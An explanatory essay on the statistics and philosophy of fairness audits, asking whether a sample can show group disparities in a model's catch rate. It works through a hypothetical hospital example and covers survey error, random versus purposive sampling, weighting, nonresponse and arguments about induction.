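# Can a data scientist know a target population well enough to detect group disparities?

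## What has to be known before a group disparity can be claimed

A group disparity is a difference between two groups in some rate, such as how often a bank approves their loans or how often a medical test finds their illness. Data scientists measure disparities to check whether a machine-learning model, a program that makes predictions about new cases from patterns in past ones, works worse for some people than for others. Researchers call this check a fairness audit. The auditor usually has only a sample that leaves out most of the people the model affects, but wants to make a claim about all of them.

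Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an auditor can know enough about the people missing from a sample to detect group disparities. Good sampling practice helps, but an auditor can follow it fully and still draw a sample that differs from the population in a way that distorts the measured disparity.

A hypothetical hospital network treats 1,000,000 patients a year and uses a model to flag those likely to deteriorate, meaning to get so much worse that they need urgent treatment. Group B, a minority, makes up 2% of the patients, and group A is everyone else. In both groups, 10% deteriorate. The model's catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of deteriorating patients it flags. It is 80% in group A and 75% in group B.

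| | Patients | Deteriorate | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 980,000 | 98,000 | 78,400 | 19,600 | 80% |
| Group B | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |

So the gap is five percentage points. If the model worked as well for group B as for group A, it would catch 100 more group B patients every year. The auditor does not know this and cannot infer it from the overall catch rate, which is 79.9% because group B supplies only 2,000 of the 100,000 cases.

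Real audits ask the same question. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, tests for gaps in true positive rates between groups of patients. But somebody has to decide what the gap is a gap *in* before testing anything. As *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) puts it, choices about groups, outcomes and populations define the claim before inference begins. The paper cites work by Simson and colleagues in which merging groups, excluding some people or evaluating on a different subset changed the fairness score while the model's predictions stayed the same. In the hospital example the target population, meaning the people the claim is about, is everyone the network treats in one calendar year. (Choosing the right target is a problem of its own.)

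Knowing the exact performance gap between groups would not settle whether a model is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that where groups differ in health, even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across them. But a data scientist must first establish that a gap exists and how large it is, which is already difficult.

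### From the population to the data

Error can enter at each of the four steps between the million patients and the auditor's spreadsheet. Survey researchers worked out these steps for polls, and the social-research textbook *Bit by Bit* explains most of them through a poll that failed in 1936. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed ballots to 10 million people to predict that year's presidential election. About 2.4 million ballots came back, and they pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.

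The first step is from the target population to the sampling frame, the list from which the researcher draws a sample. The magazine took its names mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and in 1936 people with telephones and cars were richer than most voters and leaned towards Landon. This mismatch between the list and the population is called coverage error, or frame error. It does no harm if the people missing from the list resemble the people on it, but here they did not. In the hospital network, the frame might be the central electronic record system. If one clinic still keeps its files on an older system, its patients cannot enter the audit, and their absence distorts the measured gap if the model works better or worse for them than for others in their group.

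Next the researcher selects some people from the frame. A sample drawn by chance will differ a little from the frame, and this difference is called sampling error. The *Digest* had no sampling error because it wrote to everyone on its list.

Then some of the selected people fail to answer. Only 24% of the ballots came back, and Landon's supporters were more likely to return them, so nonresponse pushed the result further in the same direction. Nonresponse also affects hospital audits that depend on a follow-up call after discharge or on consent to open a patient's file. With hospital patients, it is also hard to say who "selected" them. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* that in the United States insurance coverage and people's habits of seeking care affect who appears in health records at all, and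 that the selection process is unique to each study and often unknown.

Measurement error enters at the last step, when the data are recorded, and it can be large. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) compared eighteen income and benefit variables in a major US government survey with linked administrative records covering more than two decades. The bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of the variables. Its main source was people who took part but failed to report a benefit they had received, and nonresponse mattered less. The equivalent in the hospital is a ward where nobody writes down that a patient got worse. That patient is then missing from the count of real cases, whether or not the model had raised a flag.

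*Chinks in the armor*, a Statistics Canada article, describes a longer list of errors, which was tested at Statistics Sweden. It has seven types besides sampling error, including mistakes in data processing and in modelling. Auditors seldom have a figure for each type. According to the abstract of *Total survey error*, a review of the subject, the study designs that would let researchers estimate each component are burdensome, and most surveys do not use them. A poll's reported margin of error typically covers only sampling error.

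### Error that shrinks and error that does not

Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* separates random from systematic error with a thought experiment in which researchers run the same survey 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates is the variance, and the difference between their average and the true value is the bias.

Sampling error is part of the scatter. If the auditor draws 10,000 of the network's patients at random, about 200 will come from group B and about 20 of those will deteriorate. The estimate of group B's catch rate then rests on about 20 people and will typically be off by around 10 points. With 100,000 patients there are about 200 such cases, and the typical error falls to about 3 points because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

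Selection bias, by contrast, arises when a record's chance of entering the data is related to what the auditor wants to measure. Suppose some patients who deteriorate without a warning end up in a hospital outside the network, so their records are missing from the data. Of the 500 group B cases that the model missed, 200 are lost this way, and nothing else goes wrong. The auditor now uses every remaining record for the year, without sampling, and finds that the model caught 1,500 of 1,800 cases, or 83.3%. The catch rate for group A is 80%, so the audit reports that the model works *better* for group B, by about three points. Ten more years of such data would reduce the random error but not the bias, giving a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Kundu and colleagues note that other researchers have called this the "curse of large n."

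Vaccination surveys gave an unusually clean measurement of this effect. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the official count of first COVID-19 doses. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post and given internet access if they needed it, was off by 4.2 points.

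Their analysis splits the error of a sample average exactly into three factors:

$$\text{error} = r \, s \, \sqrt{N/n - 1}$$

The error is the sample average minus the population average. On the right, $r$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it; $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary; and the square root depends on the sample size $n$ and the population size $N$. With roughly 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and an error of 17 points, the correlation is about 0.01. That is far larger than the roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00006, that simple random sampling would typically produce, although most researchers would consider it negligible. Bradley and colleagues calculate that, as a result, the Facebook survey's weekly responses in April 2021 were less informative than a simple random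 sample of 10 people.

They could work this out because an official count existed. A hospital auditor has no outside count of how many group B cases the model caught, and would not need the audit if there were one. The data cannot replace that count either. Pfohl and colleagues argue that some systematic errors about the target population cannot be detected in the observed data without knowing how the bias arose.

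### What people mean by a "representative" sample

The usual answer, asking for a representative sample, is ambiguous because "representative" has several meanings, and a sample can satisfy one while failing another. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued six uses of the word, one of which was praise for the data with no reasoning behind it.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) takes up that catalogue and contrasts two of its senses. A *miniature* reproduces the population's proportions. A sample with *coverage* includes the population's variety, in whatever proportions. For the hospital, a miniature of 10,000 patients contains 9,800 from group A and 200 from group B. A coverage sample might take 5,000 from each, which yields about 500 group B cases, compared with 20 in the miniature. The coverage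 sample is far better for measuring the gap, but the overall catch rate computed from it without adjustment would be 77.5%, when the true figure is 79.9%.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict income from California census data, using both miniature and coverage samples. The model from the miniature predicted better on average (a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83 for one type of coverage sample). The coverage sample reduced the divergence between predictions for White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16 on their measure, and its model did better in 41 of 50 other places (the remaining states plus Puerto Rico). This test concerned data for building models, so it applies only loosely to auditing, but it does show that the two kinds of sample can give different results in practice. They also found the coverage sense in 61% of 108 papers that introduced datasets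 at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, and the miniature sense in 14%.

The older aim is a sample that is a miniature of the population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a partial survey could stand in for a full count. Some members thought the idea dangerous. By the 1920s the argument was about whether to select people by chance or pick them deliberately to match known averages. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman, who found it hard to define a representative sample, instead defined a representative *method* as one that gives good estimates on average and lets the statistician calculate their precision. Under his definition, a lopsided sample can be acceptable if the chances of selection are known.

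Chasalow and Levy also explain that a sample cannot be a miniature of its population in every respect, because it would have to match on every variable and every combination of variables, and nobody can check them all. They conclude that "representative" is a word that "can rarely stand alone". *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that in practice a sample can be representative on one parameter but not another. The auditor's sample may match the network's patients on age, sex and postcode and still have the wrong catch rate.

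The epidemiology paper *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) calls a sample representative of a well-defined target population if its results generalise to that population. A result can generalise in *estimate*, meaning that the number itself holds in the target population within a margin of error, or in *interpretation*, meaning that only the broader conclusion does. "The model catches five points fewer cases in group B" is a claim of the first kind, and "the model does worse for group B" is closer to the second. The second kind needs weaker assumptions, but selection bias can still reverse the direction of a gap, as the vanishing patients showed.

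Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, object that this definition gives researchers little help in finding out whether a result will generalise. They are right, and Rudolph and colleagues nearly concede the point when they write that the way to truly test the assumptions is to estimate the effect in the target population itself. Still, the definition describes the property an auditor needs. From here on, a representative sample is one whose value for the quantity of interest, here the gap, is close to the target population's value.

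### Three standards of knowing

How sure must the auditor be that the sample has this property? Much of the disagreement turns out to hang on the answer.

One could require proof, meaning evidence that rules out any difference between the sample's gap and the population's. A complete and accurate record of all 100,000 cases would meet this standard, but a sample practically never could. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call guarantees of representativeness "practically impossible" when there are many attributes and interactions between them. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026), on samples of software projects, reaches the same conclusion and recommends that researchers instead argue for representativeness, using figures to support the argument at each stage of sampling.

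A weaker demand is that the estimate come from a method with a known error rate. Any single result may be wrong, but the method errs only as often as stated. For example, over many repetitions, 95% of 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value. In the vaccine study, the small panel's intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, which is close to the stated rate. The Facebook survey's intervals were also labeled 95%, but they were far too narrow to achieve that rate. The stated error rate depends on an assumption about how people got into the data, and it can't be relied on when that assumption fails. KAISEN has the same limitation. Its test shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome to see how large a gap chance alone would produce, and a correction limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. These steps account for chance, but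 they would not correct for the absence of 200 patients whose records had left the network.

Bounds require even less information. The auditor reports the lowest and highest values that are compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose the outside hospitals disclose only that 200 group B patients deteriorated there. The model may have flagged anywhere from none to all of them, so group B's catch rate lies between 1,500 and 1,700 out of 2,000, or 75% to 85%. Group A's rate is 80%, so the model could be anywhere from five points worse to five points better for group B. These bounds are correct, but the auditor can't tell from them which group the model serves worse. Assuming that the model flagged at least half of the 200 would narrow the range to 80% to 85%, which looks more useful but excludes the true rate.

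Five views on the main question recur in the literature, and they differ partly over which standard to demand. People who trust random selection require a known error rate and count that as knowledge. Others would let an auditor presume that a sample is representative until someone finds a reason to doubt it, which is less than any of the three standards requires. A third group corrects the sample using known characteristics such as age and sex, and their error rates hold only if people in the data resemble people outside it who share those characteristics. Sceptics reply that nobody can show representativeness from the data. They generally have proof in mind, or else offer bounds as the most an auditor can defend. The fifth view is that a comparison between groups can be sound even when the sample is not representative, so the chosen standard should apply to the gap between groups rather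 than to the whole sample.

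## The view that random selection gives the knowledge needed

Some statisticians hold that an auditor can learn enough about a target population by choosing people from it at random, as long as the auditor knows each person's chance of selection. They argue that the auditor can then calculate how often estimates from such samples will be wrong and by how much, even if a particular sample does not resemble the population. The classic argument for this view is a paper that Jerzy Neyman read to the Royal Statistical Society in June 1934.

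### Neyman's argument against matched samples

According to the statistician Ken Brewer, who wrote a history of survey sampling, the International Statistical Institute accepted both random and purposive selection at its 1925 meeting in Rome. Purposive selection means deliberately picking people or places to match known averages. Chasalow and Levy repeat a teaching example in which someone estimates the average length of a group's right arms by picking the people whose left arms are closest to the average left arm length. This works because a person's two arms are nearly the same length.

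Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, doubted that random sampling and purposive selection deserved equal standing, and cited a large failure of purposive selection. The original forms from Italy's 1921 census were due to be destroyed, and the statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep about 15% of them for future research. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics closely matched the national ones. Because the census had covered everyone, they could also check the sample on other characteristics it had recorded. Those averages often differed from the national ones, and the spread of values was even further off, including for the original seven.

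Neyman traced the problem to an assumption that Gini and Galvani's method required, that the quantity being estimated has a linear relationship with the quantity used for matching. He plotted average income against the birth rate, one of the seven characteristics, for the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from linear. A researcher could discover this only from the sort of complete count that a sample is supposed to replace. Neyman also made up a population of nine districts. When the relationship was linear, one of the matched samples gave exactly the right average. When he made it nonlinear, the estimate from the same districts missed the true average of 3 by 2.14. An estimator designed for random samples missed by 0.08 in both cases. Neyman conceded that he could have built an example in which the matched estimate did better, but he argued that the accuracy of the random-sample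 estimator did not depend on the shape of the relationship.

The Italian failure does not by itself show that random selection would have done better. Gini and Galvani had rejected random selection because a random draw of only 29 districts, some with a million people, would rarely have come close to the national mean income. Neyman proposed drawing many small units instead. He compared the Italian design to staking £100 on one even bet rather than making a hundred £1 bets, which would almost never win or lose more than £15 or £20 in total.

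Neyman advised a survey of Polish workers to draw 1,621 small census districts at random out of 123,383. When he wrote about the survey, Poland had not yet published the census figures that would show how well this had worked. He wrote that his advice would have been sound even if the draw had turned out badly, because he could calculate that the error in the resulting actuarial figures would exceed 4.5% only one time in a hundred. Brewer writes that random selection gradually became mandatory over the two decades after the 1925 meeting in Rome.

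### What random selection guarantees

In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming explained the role of chance with a container of apples. A shopper who inspects the top layer learns about the rest only if the apples are well mixed, and may be misled if the grocer has put the best ones on top. Using random numbers to select a sample serves the same purpose as mixing the apples.

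If the hospital auditor uses random numbers to pick patients from a list, nothing about a patient affects the draw, so no characteristic will be consistently over- or underrepresented in the samples. This holds for age, which the network records, for living alone, which it may not record, and for whether the model caught the patient's deterioration, which the auditor wants to find out. The auditor does not have to know how many patients live alone or whether living alone matters. In the formula from the vaccination surveys, random selection keeps the correlation $r$ close to zero for any characteristic. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who thought that only a random sample justified the step from "representativeness which has been tested, to representativeness where no test is possible."

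In the same paper, Neyman proposed the term "confidence interval" for a range that the researcher calculates from the sample by a fixed rule. The 95% guarantee, however, is only the rule's success rate over repeated samples.

Suppose the auditor draws 5,000 patients at random from each group. About 500 in each sample will deteriorate, and the estimated gap will have a margin of about five percentage points either way. If 1,000 auditors did this independently, about 50 of their intervals would not contain the true gap of five points. One of those auditors might find that the model caught 385 of 500 cases in group A and 390 of 500 in group B. The interval would then run from about six points worse for group A to four points worse for group B, which excludes the true gap. The auditor would have done nothing wrong and could not detect the error from the data. Frederick Stephan, whom Chasalow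 and Levy also quote, remarked in 1939 that it is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw" to hear that the errors balance out in the long run.

The 95% also applies to one quantity at a time, so an auditor who calculates intervals for 100 characteristics should expect about five of them to miss the true value. With few cases, such as 20, intervals from the usual formulas can miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

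Arthur Bowley, a pioneer of survey sampling in Britain, raised a deeper objection in the discussion after Neyman's talk. He wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". He wanted to know the chance that the population's value lay within the limits, but he said he could conclude from Neyman's method only that either the value lay there or something improbable had happened. Calculating the chance he wanted would require first judging which values were plausible, a step Neyman said he had eliminated.

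Bowley was right that a 95% interval from one audit does not imply a 95% probability that the gap lies inside it. How much this matters depends on who uses the result. A regulator who receives 1,000 such audits can plan for about 50 wrong intervals. A hospital with a single audit knows that its method rarely fails, and has to decide how far to rely on that.

### From the list to the estimate

The recommended procedure starts with the sampling frame, which here is the network's list of everyone it treated during the year. The auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Neyman recommended this over one draw from the whole list because it makes estimates more precise when members of a stratum resemble each other. It also lets the auditor decide how many people come from each group. Taking 5,000 from each group, which gives group B far more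 than its 2% share, is called oversampling group B. (Equal numbers are convenient here, but are not always the best split.)

Oversampling gives patients unequal chances. Bowley had written in 1910 that everyone should have nearly the same chance of inclusion. Modern theory drops this requirement, as Chasalow and Levy explain, because the researcher can use the chances as weights if they are known. A group B patient has a chance of 5,000 in 20,000, or 1 in 4, so each one in the sample stands for 4 patients. A group A patient has a chance of 5,000 in 980,000, or 1 in 196, and stands for 196. An average draw would give these figures:

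| | Patients sampled | Weight | Cases in sample | Caught in sample | Estimated cases | Estimated caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,000 | 196 | 500 | 400 | 98,000 | 78,400 |
| Group B | 5,000 | 4 | 500 | 375 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The last two columns add up to 79,900 caught out of 100,000 cases, so the weights turn the lopsided sample's 77.5% into the correct overall catch rate of 79.9%.

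Statisticians call this calculation the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. To estimate a total $T$ for the population, such as the number of cases the model caught, it adds up

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is the value for person $i$ (1 for a caught case and 0 for anyone else), and $\pi_i$ is that person's chance of selection. A group B patient turns up in a quarter of all possible samples and counts as 4 each time, so over all the samples the patient counts as 1 on average. The same holds for everyone on the list, so the estimate is right on average whatever the values of $y$ happen to be. A catch rate is one estimated total divided by another, which introduces a small bias that fades as the sample grows.

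The weights don't affect the gap in this design, because everyone within a group has the same weight, which cancels out of that group's catch rate. They would matter if the auditor had also oversampled within a group, for instance by taking extra group B patients from a small clinic. If the model worked badly there, the unweighted catch rate for group B would be too low.

An auditor who divides the list into strata uses prior knowledge, as Gini and Galvani did, but a mistake does less harm. If the strata turn out to be unrelated to the catch rate, the estimate is less precise than it might have been, but the auditor can still calculate its precision. Neyman's only condition for avoiding bias was that the sample include units from every stratum.

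### Unknown chances and zero chances

The argument so far assumes that the auditor gets data on every person drawn. Chasalow and Levy note that when American officials replaced volunteer crop reporters with random samples of farmers, the officials faced a new problem, because farmers who had no choice about being selected could still refuse to answer.

Suppose the auditor can find out whether discharged patients deteriorated only by telephoning them. In the group B sample, the model caught 375 of the patients who deteriorated and missed 125. The auditor reaches 80% of the caught patients, perhaps because the ward has stayed in touch with them, but only 40% of the missed ones. That leaves 300 caught and 50 missed, a catch rate of 85.7% instead of 75%. If caught and missed patients in group A are equally likely to answer, the measured rate for group A stays at 80%, and the audit wrongly shows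 the model working better for group B.

The weights are now wrong. A caught patient's chance of ending up in the data is $\frac{1}{4} \times 0.8$, or 1 in 5, and a missed patient's is $\frac{1}{4} \times 0.4$, or 1 in 10. Weights of 5 and 10 would recover the true totals of 1,500 and 500. But the auditor cannot calculate these weights, because the auditor set only the 1 in 4 and does not know the 0.8 and 0.4, which the patients determined.

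Even governments with large budgets struggle to get responses to their surveys. According to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), response to the household survey behind the US unemployment rate fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025. Response to the matching survey of employers fell from 62% to 42%. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that its Labour Force Survey had a response rate of 25.1% in the first quarter of 2026, up slightly from the quarter before.

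From October 2023 to February 2024, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended publications that used the Labour Force Survey because of quality problems. The number of responses has since nearly returned to its level before the pandemic, partly because ONS now selects more households. The confidence intervals for the employment rate are also back to their old width, although the response rate is still lower. These intervals reflect how many people answered, so they can narrow without ONS learning anything more about the people who did not.

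It is tempting to treat the response rate as a measure of how wrong a survey is likely to be. A simple identity shows why it is a poor one. If $R$ is the share of selected people who respond, then

$$\text{bias} = (1 - R) \times (\text{respondents' average} - \text{nonrespondents' average})$$

In the telephone example, 30% of group B's cases did not answer. The catch rate was 85.7% among those who answered and 50% among those who did not, so the bias is 0.3 × 35.7, or 10.7 points. If the two catch rates had been equal, there would have been no bias even with a response rate of 10%. An auditor who knows the response rate can work out the share of cases that did not answer, but learns nothing about the difference in catch rates.

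The evidence fits this. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies that had measured the bias, and the National Academies summarise the result as very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics cites the same work on the page where it publishes its own response rates. *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias* reports two studies designed to isolate the relationship, and found that samples with response rates as low as 10% can be highly accurate in certain cases.

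Response rates still matter, although some people concluded that they don't. Wagner (2017), in *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, quotes a later analysis that found response rates to be weak predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant". He reads the rate as a limit on how large the bias can get. The identity supports this reading, since a 40-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents produces a bias of only two points at 95% response but 30 points at 25% response.

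The US household survey shows how hard it is to tell how much nonresponse biases a real survey. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, cite research in which people who had said they were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to miss later interviews, so the official unemployment rate could be too low. Yet the studies GAO reviewed found little nonresponse bias in that rate. Both findings could be true if the effect is small, but the studies GAO reviewed cover nothing after 2021, and response rates have fallen since.

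People outside the sampling frame are a harder problem, because they have no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct for that. Even a perfectly random sample of the network's records could not include the 200 missed cases with no record there, so its estimate of group B's catch rate would still average 83.3%. The 95% interval would have its stated coverage for the rate among patients on the list, but the audit is meant to measure the rate among all patients.

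### Follow-up and existing records

Defenders of random selection have a good answer to nonresponse, at least in theory. They would sample again from the people who did not respond. In the telephone example, the auditor could choose one in three of group B's nonrespondents at random and send staff to trace them all. This would find about 50 more cases, 25 caught and 25 missed. Each would stand for 4 × 3 = 12 patients. Adding them to the original respondents, who still count as 4 each, gives the correct totals of 1,500 caught and 500 missed. The auditor would again know each patient's chance of being included, but the estimate would be less precise because 50 people now stand for 600.

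But this works fully only if the staff reach everyone they pursue. Otherwise some people's chances of being included are still unknown, though for a smaller group. Survey managers also have reasons to focus on people who are easier to interview. *Science and survey management* discusses a round of the National Survey of Family Growth, an American survey, in which the last phase of fieldwork concentrated on areas with many unfinished cases and on people who were more likely to respond. This approach tends to produce a larger sample at a lower cost per interview, but it may do little to reduce bias if the people who are hard to reach differ from those who are interviewed.

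Surveyors also can't fully control response rates. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, the Census Bureau did not send its usual letters to households before their first interview. It returned to normal procedures in December. Miller and Pitts found that 12 of 13 monthly response rates for households that joined around or after the shutdown were below the earlier trend, though not all by a statistically clear margin.

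Defenders can point to the small postal panel in the vaccination study, which came much closer to the truth than surveys many times its size. But their better reply to an auditor is that many audits do not need anyone to answer a survey. Neyman observed that it is easier to select randomly from cards or sheets of paper than from people who live miles apart, and he mentioned a study of sickness among Lancashire cotton workers that drew its sample from insurance records. Even paper records caused him trouble, because census forms came in bundles and he could not easily draw individuals from them. An auditor can draw individual records from a hospital database, and will obtain nearly all of a sample of 10,000 if the network may open patients' files without asking each of them.

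Records that cover almost everyone also let an auditor check a sample. US states hold unemployment insurance records covering about 97% of employment, and BLS uses them every year to correct its survey of employers. The latest correction lowered the employment estimate for March 2025 by 0.5%. GAO notes that some of the error in these estimates comes from the model BLS uses for businesses that open and close, so the correction does not measure nonresponse alone.

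An auditor with a million records might still take a sample, because the records may not be accurate enough as they stand. If a ward never recorded that a patient deteriorated, clinicians have to work it out from the chart. They could do this carefully for 10,000 randomly chosen patients, but hardly for a million.

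## The view that a sample may be presumed representative

Many auditors cannot draw patients at random. A hospital gives them some records, and they do not know how those records were chosen. Some philosophers hold that these auditors may still presume the records are representative until they have a reason to doubt it.

The case for this view comes from a much older dispute about induction, which is reasoning from the observed to the unobserved. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that such reasoning assumes nature is uniform, which people could learn only by induction, so any justification would be circular. In *The Ground of Induction* (1947) the American philosopher Donald Williams claimed to have solved Hume's problem with elementary probability theory. The Australian philosopher David Stove defended and improved the argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986).

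### Most samples match

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, explain the argument with a barrel of 100,000 balls, a third each blue, yellow and black. Someone takes out 1,000. In more than 99% of the possible sets of 1,000 balls, each colour's share is within five percentage points of one third. This can be established by counting sets, without looking at any balls. So a person who knows nothing else about the draw should expect roughly equal shares.

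An auditor has to reason in the other direction, from a known sample to an unknown population. Williams's answer was that matching is symmetrical. If the sample's proportion is close to the population's, then the population's is close to the sample's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Most large subsets of a population roughly match it in the proportion of members that have a given property, whatever that proportion is.
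2. This sample is a large subset of the population.
3. So this sample probably matches the population.
4. So the population probably has the property in roughly the proportion found in the sample.

The opening premise is a mathematical fact about finite populations, and it holds however big the population is. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden, 2021) calculates that well over 99% of subsets with 20,000 members match the population to within one percentage point, even in the least favourable case, where half the population has the property. The step to "probably" in the third line is the same one people take when they know that 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red and so are 99% confident that the next ball drawn will be red. Williams in effect imagined a second barrel containing every possible sample, and treated the sample in hand as one draw from it.

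Suppose the hospital gives the auditor the records of 500 of group B's 2,000 deteriorating patients. More than 99% of the possible sets of 500 have a catch rate within five points of the true 75%. On Williams's reasoning, the auditor may be confident that the rate in these 500 records is that close to the true rate, even though nobody chose them at random.

### Ravens, dogs and sealed rooms

Several reviewers objected that the argument works only if the person knows that the selection was fair. Giaquinto (1987), in *D. C. Stove The Rationality of Induction*, a review of Stove's book, imagined that a high proportion of ravens are not black, but that these birds live in remote places, are hard to spot, and are easily mistaken for other species. Birdwatchers' samples would then probably contain too many black ravens. Most possible sets of ravens would still match the whole population, but the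 birdwatchers would be unlikely to collect one of them.

Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, similarly argued that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's scepticism survives once someone states it. He also argued that no sample is large enough if it comes from only one stretch of a population. An auditor with records from January to June might find a catch rate of 75%. This fits a model that catches 75% all year and, equally well, one that catches 75% through June and 60% afterwards. More records from those months would not help the auditor tell the two apart.

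Campbell and Franklin reply that it is enough to have no reason to think a sample biased, and that nobody needs to know it is unbiased. They imagine sending a dog to fetch a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. If someone has trained the dog to avoid red, one should not expect a red ball. But the mere possibility of such training is no reason for doubt, since someone could equally well have trained the dog to avoid yellow or blue. Similarly, if a birdwatcher learns that all the birds in a valley are orange, whatever colour they are elsewhere, a sample of ravens from that valley no longer supports a conclusion about ravens in other places. Without such information, they think it would be irrational to withhold belief.

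Campbell and Franklin's response to another of Indurkhya's examples shows how little it takes to remove the presumption. A sealed room holds a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes balls out through a slot one at a time, taking each back before passing out the next. After 3,000 passes, 95% of the balls shown have been black. Indurkhya thought nobody should conclude that about 95% of the balls in the room are black, because the person inside might be using the same two balls over and over. Campbell and Franklin agree, but only because the set-up is suspicious. Presumably they would also reject an auditor's conclusion about a population if the company selling the model had chosen the records.

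They also repeat Williams's complaint that it is "extortionate and self-contradictory" to demand proof that a sample is unbiased. To know that the sample matches the population, one would already have to know the population's composition, and then one wouldn't need a sample. This is a good answer to a critic who demands to know that the sample matches, but a critic can ask only for evidence that the sample was drawn at random. An auditor can know that random numbers picked the patients without knowing how many of them the model caught.

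Campbell and Franklin think the selection need not be random, and here they have a point. Someone who always takes ball number 85 out of 100 can still expect it to be red if 99 of the balls are red. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, which is doubtful about Stove's argument overall, gives a more exact example. A tube holds 100 white balls in single file, and someone chooses a position by lot and paints the ball there black. A person who is certain to take the ball at the left end can be 99% confident that it is white, even though the choice of ball was not random. The choice only has to be unconnected with the colour. An auditor could safely take the first 500 cases of the year, provided that the time of year has nothing to do with whether the model catches a case.

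So both sides can accept that selection should be unrelated to the thing being measured. They disagree about whether the auditor must have evidence of this or may assume it.

Campbell and Franklin give one more argument for presuming that a sample is representative. People who trust random sampling reason that most large random samples match the population, that this is a large random sample, and that it therefore probably matches. Campbell and Franklin argue that the premises remain true and the reasoning keeps the same form without the word "random", and they ask why anyone should accept the argument only when the sample is random.

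One answer is that people should use the most specific information they have. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, discusses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's version of this rule. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough within a year, but 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. A prediction for a 21-year-old with tuberculosis should use the 97% figure. Williamson finds such judgments natural but shows that together they contradict standard Bayesian theory, so the rule is hard to state properly. An auditor usually knows more about a sample than its size. If it consists of patients who agreed to a follow-up call, the auditor should ask how often samples of willing patients match the population, which counting subsets cannot show. Williams's defenders can reply that Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class *with reliable statistics*.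 Without such statistics for willing patients, they would fall back on the count of all subsets.

### Usually right, or credible this time

The last step of the argument has a deeper problem, which arises even when the selection is random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains it with a distinction from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The mathematics shows that the statement "my sample roughly matches the population" is *usually right* over many samples, but it does not follow that the statement is *credible* for a particular sample once someone has seen its contents. Bowley made much the same complaint about Neyman's confidence intervals.

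Suppose that 99 out of every 100 models of a certain type catch 75% of group B's cases, and the remaining one catches 50%. For either rate, at least 95% of random samples of 20 cases will show a catch rate within 20 points of the model's true rate. Suppose also that 10,000 auditors each test a different model on 20 random cases. About 9,900 of them have a model that catches 75%, and about 98 of these auditors will find that it caught exactly 10 of the 20. About 100 have a model that catches 50%, and about 18 of these will find the same. So although nearly all the samples come within 20 points of the true rate, only about 18 of the 116 or so that show a catch rate of 50% do, which is about 15%.

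Williams's defenders could say that these auditors' background knowledge ought to override the presumption. That seems right. But an auditor with no such knowledge still has to make an assumption about which catch rates are plausible before calculating how credible the result is, and the counting argument was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

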